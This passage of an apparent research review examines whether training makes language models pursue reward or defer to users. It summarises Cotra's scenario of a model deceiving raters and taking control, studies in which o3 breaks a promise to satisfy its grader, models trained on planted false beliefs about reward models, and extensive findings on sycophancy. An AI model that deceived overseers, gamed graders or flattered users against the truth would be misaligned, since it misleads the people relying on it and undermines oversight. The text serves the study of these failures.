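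*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers getting the missing facts from the model itself. In its version of the guarded diamond example, an AI protects the diamond by predicting what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. An AI that correctly predicts that picture has presumably taken the tampering into account, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere inside it. The developers add a component called a reporter, which uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

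Training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. These correspond, respectively, to the honest policy and the predictive policy in Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 labels, 20 of which are wrong because the video fooled the labeller. The human simulator can match all 1,000, but the direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the simulator. If experts correct the 20 mistakes, both match all 1,000 and the labels no longer favour either. For the labels to favour the translator, developers would need correct labels for cases that would fool people, which people can't reliably provide.

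A human simulator would look very deferential because it would never contradict someone who had watched the same video. But it would agree only because it copied people's conclusions, including their mistakes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that training could produce a human simulator, though they think translation may well be the more natural solution, because the AI already understands the scene. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that labels alone can't guarantee honest reporting, but they don't estimate how often training would go wrong.

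### Does reward become the goal?

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* follows the bolder form of the view to an alarming conclusion. In it, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks. Alex becomes a skilled planner and learns a lot about its own situation, including how its training works and how its raters think. The raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Because training pushes Alex towards higher reward, Alex learns to play what Cotra calls the training game, behaving well wherever raters can tell the difference and deceiving them where deception earns more reward.

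While people remain in control, the damage is limited. Later, Magma has many copies of Alex do scientific research that people can no longer follow in detail. Taking control would then let Alex secure high rewards permanently, or protect whatever other goals it had picked up. If people caught an attempt and punished it, they might only teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on varied tasks is enough to produce such models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She considers the second plausible, but adopts the other two to simplify the discussion, without claiming they are true. Her forecast also depends on an inference that is easy to miss, that because training selects for reward, the model acts in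 order to get it.

Alex Turner rejects that step in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022. In methods such as PPO, reward determines which of the model's computations training strengthens. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing information about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, none of those tendencies gives it a reason to press the button. Pressing it might even train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

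Turner also objects to the argument from selection. If the bin is in a blue room, training selects for reaching blue rooms as much as for reaching reward, yet nobody expects the robot to learn to seek blue rooms. Training selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward, including doing the task.

The reply does not affect the modest form of the view. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. The robot hand and the models studied by Wen and colleagues both learned behaviour that scored well, but neither was given that choice.

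This argument is weaker against the bolder form of the view when the trainee is a language model. The rubbish-collecting robot starts with no concept of reward, so training has no reasoning about reward to strengthen. A language model has already been pretrained on text about reward, graders and AI training when reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case. Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen reasoning about reward learned in pretraining, but still doubts that ordinary training will make models pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

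### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents containing 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), which later analysed the model. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed biases, and it also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

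A general tendency to do what reward models score highly would lead a model to change how it writes computer code, which a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not do by itself. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn such a tendency, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers set out to create it.

OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for similar reasoning in models nobody had trained to produce it. They examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. As this training went on, the model reasoned more often about how its work might be scored or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training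 included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one test the model reasoned more about oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

Later training greatly reduced this reasoning on one test but only slightly on another. On an impossible programming task, it appeared in 62.1% of samples from the late capabilities version and 58.3% from the released model. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, the reasoning appeared in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

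A model can reason about a grader without trying to satisfy it. In several tests, reasoning about grading increased while misconduct stayed about as common as before. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that any capable model will consider where its input came from, so such reasoning does not necessarily show a special interest in reward.

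A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. In the second copy's documents, the grader prefers single ones and the leadership prefers double. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use double quotation marks and the second should use single ones.

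The opposing preferences matter because, in earlier trials where the documents described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that copied the grader's style in those trials might therefore have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: users, the developer or the grader. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but in three out of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader to begin with.

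They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

In one test of honesty, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

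The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it much more honest, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished. Whether this model behaved well apparently depended a great deal on what it expected to be rewarded for.

Training that teaches models to cheat seems to strengthen their tendency to satisfy the grader. On a simple choice of coding style, documents about the grader shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests, the shift was 86 points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings from Anthropic that models may represent their graders internally without mentioning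 them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

These results make it hard to argue that language models ignore what scores them. They don't settle the dispute with Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The promise test also didn't offer a choice between reward and finishing the task, since the model that broke its promise to satisfy the grader completed the task too.

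The late version of o3 had received no safety training, all the tests involved code or office tasks, and the grader in the documents scored code automatically. The experiments therefore support the bolder view mainly for training with automatic checks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human preferences might be most sensitive to its grader in conversation, but they did not test one. They also compared the other authorities with each other and found that the balance between users and OpenAI's leadership changed little over the same training.

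## Whether the learned reward favours agreement over truth

How a trained model treats a mistaken user depends heavily on which responses earned high scores in training. The argument that preference training teaches deference assumes that people reward agreement with a user's beliefs. Researchers have now measured this in both raters' choices and reward models' scores.

### Agreement with mistaken users in 2023

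The best-known early study is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All five are several generations old, so how often they deferred to users is no longer a guide to current models. The study's analysis of preference data remains more useful, and later researchers still use its test questions.

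Each assistant faced four tasks. Its comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem were warmer if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and cooler if the user disliked it. It sometimes dropped a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", even if it had put its certainty above 95%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet if asked.

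To see whether human feedback had rewarded agreement with the user, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Using only these features, a statistical model correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

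With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The effect of matching is a little hard to interpret because the feature combines users' beliefs with their preferences, and a rater can reasonably reward an answer for respecting the user's preferences.

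Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs using 266 misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception, and the researchers kept the answer that a reward model rated most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

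Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so their errors look more like failures to recognise the truth than a preference for flattery.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. The chosen answers were less sycophantic still when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation before scoring. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must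 have contributed. Human raters' preferences also don't fully explain the reward model, because its training on harmlessness used AI judgments.

### When the user is right

An answer that agrees with a user may be correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones before looking at what raters chose. An AI grader classified each claim and rated how far each answer endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

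The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human preferences: the Anthropic data, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of judgments from people in five countries. The last two columns below show how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Preference data | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
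|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Arena data and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the Anthropic data, raters rewarded agreement mainly where it was deserved. Arena's voters rewarded it most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, as critics of preference training would predict. However, the grader decided whether the user was wrong, which is harder to establish for moral and personal matters than for facts.

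Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels may rightly reward agreement and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. However, they examined only the labels and did not train a model on them.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also found that chosen answers tend to be more sycophantic than rejected ones, yet preference training increased sycophancy in only four of their nine comparisons. Evidently, a sycophantic bias in the preference labels doesn't determine whether training will make a model more sycophantic.

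### How optimisation amplifies a lean

Shapira and colleagues worked out what does settle it, at least in theory. Take a prompt in which the user states a false claim, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In the exact solution of the penalised RLHF objective, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales. If that multiplier is the answer's weight, then

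change in agreement rate = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

Agreement is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and all averages are over the starting model's answers. The new agreement rate is the average of agreement times weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old rate gives the covariance of agreement and weight, divided by the average weight.

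Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight, on average, than corrections. The same formula would apply to long answers or funny ones. It can also be written in terms of odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

When β is small, the weights are nearly proportional to the rewards, and the direction of the change in sycophancy depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the corrections. If the gap is positive, training with a small β makes the model more sycophantic.

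The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all possible pairs of the two kinds. They prove that, with unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. If the formula fits imperfectly, a large enough bias still guarantees that agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward. For instance, when all the probabilities involved lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.2 is enough as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

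The bias is towards agreeing with the user, whatever the user thinks. Raters could favour answers that agree with the user whether the user is a climate sceptic or an alarmist, so balancing the opinions in a dataset would not remove the bias.

### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which is close to the largest advantage Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one score and every correction another, and the Bradley–Terry gap between them is 0.2. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with the false claim 30% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 30 to 70, or 0.43. With β at 5, training multiplies those odds by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. The new odds are 1.17, so the model now agrees about 54% of the time.

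Training changes a model much less if it starts out more certain. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the same training would have raised that rate to 2.7%. The same biased labels can therefore do great damage on questions where the starting model is uncertain and almost none where it is certain.

The mean gap can be negative even when a majority of raters favour agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the mean gap in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Very light training would therefore make this model slightly less sycophantic.

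With harder training, at a β of 5, the fawning answers almost disappear, the more tasteful agreeing answers become more common, and agreement rises from 30% to about 75%. The mean gap is therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few corrections with very high scores prevail as β grows.

### Taking the bonus away

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

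penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if that is negative. In the simple example, it is (1/5) × log 2.7, or 0.2. This cancels the gap, multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves agreement at 30%. In the example with the fawning answers, the penalty is 0.38, even though the mean gap is negative.

They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to ordinary RLHF. The penalty changes how often the model agrees rather than corrects, but leaves the relative probabilities of the answers within each group as RLHF would have set them, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good answers. It also keeps the starting model's 30% rate of sycophantic answers.

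Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain false claims. This holds agreement steady only on average, so it may rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions require a developer to know which claims are false, because penalising agreement with true ones would reward contrariness. Both also need a way to detect agreement, which people often express through tone or selective emphasis. A policy trained with the penalty could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

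The paper doesn't test the penalty, but other researchers have tried cruder ones. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to find signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward by adding up separate scores for behaviours described in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They raised the penalty on sycophancy, selected the answers that scored best and trained three models to imitate them. Afterwards, each model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it. This held for arguments as well, although the training had covered only poems and maths solutions. The user's opinion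 still had some effect, and imitating selected answers optimises the scores less strongly than reinforcement learning would. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than simpler penalties like this one.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI oversight, but Gaebler and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They had the AI models rank answers with guidance from the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and estimated from the rankings how much weight each behaviour carried. The weight on sycophancy was still positive for Gemma, almost zero for Qwen and negative for OpenAI's open model.

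Written criteria can introduce the problem too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for grading rubrics that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values and, separately, on rubrics for their opposites. Agreement with claims that deserved correction averaged 39.9% after training on the original values and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

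### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

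The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models.

The 30–40% is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher regardless of what the answer claims. Some prompts contained no false claim to correct. In one example from the paper, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue.

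Reward models also vary more than those three do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had picked the right answer switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the reward model and the questions. On school maths problems, it was 60% for a Qwen-based reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and 25% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI switched 76% of the time on the same problems, so size alone does little to prevent switching.

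Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They split the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, had a different model answer each prompt several times, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second.

This result is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The more informative finding is that scores for answers one model wrote to instructions predicted which of another model's ordinary answers the reward model would pick. The result also helps explain the mixed effects in the 2023 study, since a single reward model can reduce sycophancy on one kind of question and increase it on another.

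The second model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. The theory explains this result less well, because if the reward favours correction on most prompts, training could easily have reduced sycophancy overall, unless the prompts where it favours agreement have larger reward gaps or the starting model's answers to them vary more. The researchers used an existing PPO model rather than training one against the rewards they had measured, so they can't tell which gaps caused the increase.

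The theory itself also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

### Whether people reward agreement with themselves

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater who knows the user is wrong may still choose the answer that seems kinder. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks correct to both.

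If shared mistakes matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the labeller then always shares the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters does.

They did not test the conjecture, and the evidence so far is indirect. Batista and Griffiths describe research in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, the Anthropic and Arena data lean most strongly towards agreement, and both come largely from people judging replies to their own messages. But those datasets also differ from Community Alignment in their topics, raters and the question raters were asked, and any of these differences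 could explain the contrast.

Independent raters can also favour false answers that agree with the user. In the 2023 study, crowdworkers chose convincing falsehoods in reply to other people's misconceptions. A rater who believes the same myth as the user will make the same mistake. Having independent raters label the answers should therefore help most with beliefs that few people share, such as a user's high opinion of their own poem, and least with common misconceptions.

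### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory involves users who rated replies to their own messages. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

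According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

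Shapira and colleagues' result shows how that could happen without any signal being badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal favours correcting a false claim by 0.3 points and user ratings favour agreeing with it by 0.5. If user ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, it still favours correction, by 0.14. If they make up 50%, it favours agreement by 0.1. With β at 5, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would end up agreeing 18% of the time with the 20% weight and 41% with the 50% weight.

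OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the new signal. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small number of users seemed to like the new model in a trial, but a trial that measures whether people like a model can't be expected to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users.

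OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that the company found user ratings could favour agreeable answers, but weaker evidence of how much those ratings contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training with each change removed in turn. The company also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in 14 models without retraining them. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini.

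OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. It later changed the reward as well. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the company's 2025 report on GPT-5 describes a training signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

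## Which stage of training produces deference

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the sycophancy must have come from either pretraining or imitating example answers.

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which stage of training produces deference. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues described a user's background and opinions to a model, then asked which of two positions the model supported. Large models tended to side with the user regardless of how much RLHF they had received, even with none. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist put some of the same questions to OpenAI's base models and found little or no such tendency, although later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar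 and colleagues (2026) argue that conflicts like this come partly from how researchers measure deference.

### Push and firmness

Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on how strongly a suggestion influences the model, but also on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. A model's firmness is the lead of its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds, before anyone suggests anything. The push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes:

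push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

A user's suggestion can shift two models equally but change the answer of only one. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a particular wrong one by 1.5 in log-odds, or 82% to 18%, and a user's suggestion of the wrong answer shifts the log-odds towards it by 2.5. The lead becomes −1, so the model now favours the wrong answer by 73% to 27%. If a post-trained version of the same model starts with a lead of 6, or 99.8%, the same shift leaves a lead of 3.5, or 97%, and the answer doesn't change.

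Over many questions, this can make a model look more independent than it is. Suppose the base model's leads on five questions are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 5. A push of 2.5 overturns three answers. If post-training multiplies every lead by four, the same push overturns only one. If post-training also doubles the push, the model changes two answers, which is still fewer than the base model changes, even though the push is twice as strong.

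Yao and colleagues found large differences in firmness among 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from Llama's base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. As a result, when a suggestion came with the question, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, although the suggestion pushed them at least as much. The larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct.

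De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much the same in 56 models of up to 32 billion parameters from six families. On questions that both versions of a model got right without pressure, instruction tuning typically raised the true answer's lead by 10.75. Pressure changed 16.3% of the tuned models' answers, compared with 23.3% of the base models'. The same pressure shifted the tuned models' log-odds slightly more, but not detectably more relative to the spread of their own leads.

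The benefit depended on model size. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. De Marez and colleagues also point out that training a model to be less overconfident could reduce the lead that protects its correct answers. A developer who checked only accuracy and calibration would not notice this reduction.

### What base models make of a claim

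Yao and colleagues tested whether models weigh sources differently, using 40 sentences that each named an answer option but varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor sways a model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and ran them on base models and their released descendants in five lineages, using four sets of questions. The effect went in the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 resulting comparisons.

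This is good evidence that models learn to treat sources differently during pretraining, as defenders of the reliability view suggested. But the ranking they learn only partly reflects reliability. Some of the ten comparisons differ only in wording, and a user who insisted on an answer generally influenced models more than a professor who stated one.

Merely naming an option also produced much of the push. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a statement from a stranger described as nearly always wrong had about the same effect as this bare mention, and a professor's statement pushed the model about one point more. No model became less confident in an answer when someone described as nearly always wrong endorsed it, as a model that weighed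 testimony correctly would.

Post-training changed the size of these effects more than their order. Models began to discount unreliable sources slightly. The influence of professors and users also rose to between two and four points above a bare mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed roughly the same in Llama. Larger base models gave professors more weight relative to users. The user's advantage over the professor fell from 0.75 points in Llama's 8-billion-parameter base model to 0.13 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so part of the deference to expertise seems to come from pretraining at scale.

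Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a user's wrong suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier reply from the assistant. For questions a model got right without the cue, they compared how often it kept its answer with how often it switched to the one the cue favoured.

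| Model family | Switched, base | Switched, released | Cases counted, base | Cases counted, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% | 3,173 | 12,686 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 32% | 3,987 | 16,458 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 50% | 1,437 | 11,290 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 65% | 3,707 | 11,046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 24% | 10,248 | 15,583 |

Four of the five base models hardly ever followed the cue, but these low rates are weak evidence about how base models treat a claim when they can answer properly. Llama's base model contributed only a quarter as many cases as its released version, which suggests that it often failed to give the right letter even without a cue. With a simpler prompt, Yao and colleagues found the two models almost equally accurate on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 64% and 67%. Something about Gupta and colleagues' prompts evidently made it hard for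 base models to answer properly.

Gupta and colleagues' analysis of internal activity fits better with a role for pretraining. They used a base model's activity on a prompt to predict whether a cue in the prompt would mislead the released model. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the predictions scored 0.70, compared with 0.54 when the researchers removed the suggestion. Guessing would score 0.50. Removing most other cues barely changed the score. Base models therefore represent users' suggestions to some extent, and post-training seems to strengthen this.

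### Giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness. The base versions of Llama and Mistral dropped at most 20% of their answers in any fifth, and Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20% only in its two least firm fifths. All three dropped almost none of their firmest answers. Released models mostly dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

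In these lineages, models therefore give way to a bare objection largely because of post-training. However, base models also gave way on one set of questions with only two options, and OLMo 2's base model could not be tested because it stopped answering with a letter. A base model may repeat its previous answer because text tends to stay consistent, without evaluating the objection.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted the wrong answer 12–52% of the time when the sentence "I think the answer is B" came with the question, and 61–100% of the time when it came as a reply to their answer. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, and Llama and Mistral gave up nearly all of theirs.

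A model that treated the user's objection as evidence would abandon its least firm answers first. The released Qwen2.5 did this, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Most of the other models behaved as though the user's disagreement was enough reason to change an answer, which is closer to deference. Llama's base model gave up about half its answers at every level of firmness, so base models don't always keep their answers either.

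Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much more deference before post-training. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 saved during pretraining. In each trial, the model read a short moral story, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, running every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

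They counted only the switching that pressure caused beyond what followed a neutral remark. Without this control, much of the instability in unfinished models would look like sycophancy. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B had on average a 46% chance of dropping the verdict after a remark that didn't challenge it.

In most lineages, pressure had a clear effect before post-training began. For OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced data containing instructions. In K2-Horizon the effect was present in the earliest checkpoint tested, while in Apertus 8B it rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising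 in some lineages and falling in others.

Two differences help reconcile these findings with those of Yao and colleagues. First, a model that has chosen the correct answer to a factual question has some reason to keep it, whereas a model assigned a random verdict may switch under pressure to the one it would have given anyway. Second, the meaning of "base model" varies. OLMo 3 was trained on instruction data before supervised fine-tuning, and the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. That may be why Qwen2.5's base model was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' results, though they couldn't test this.

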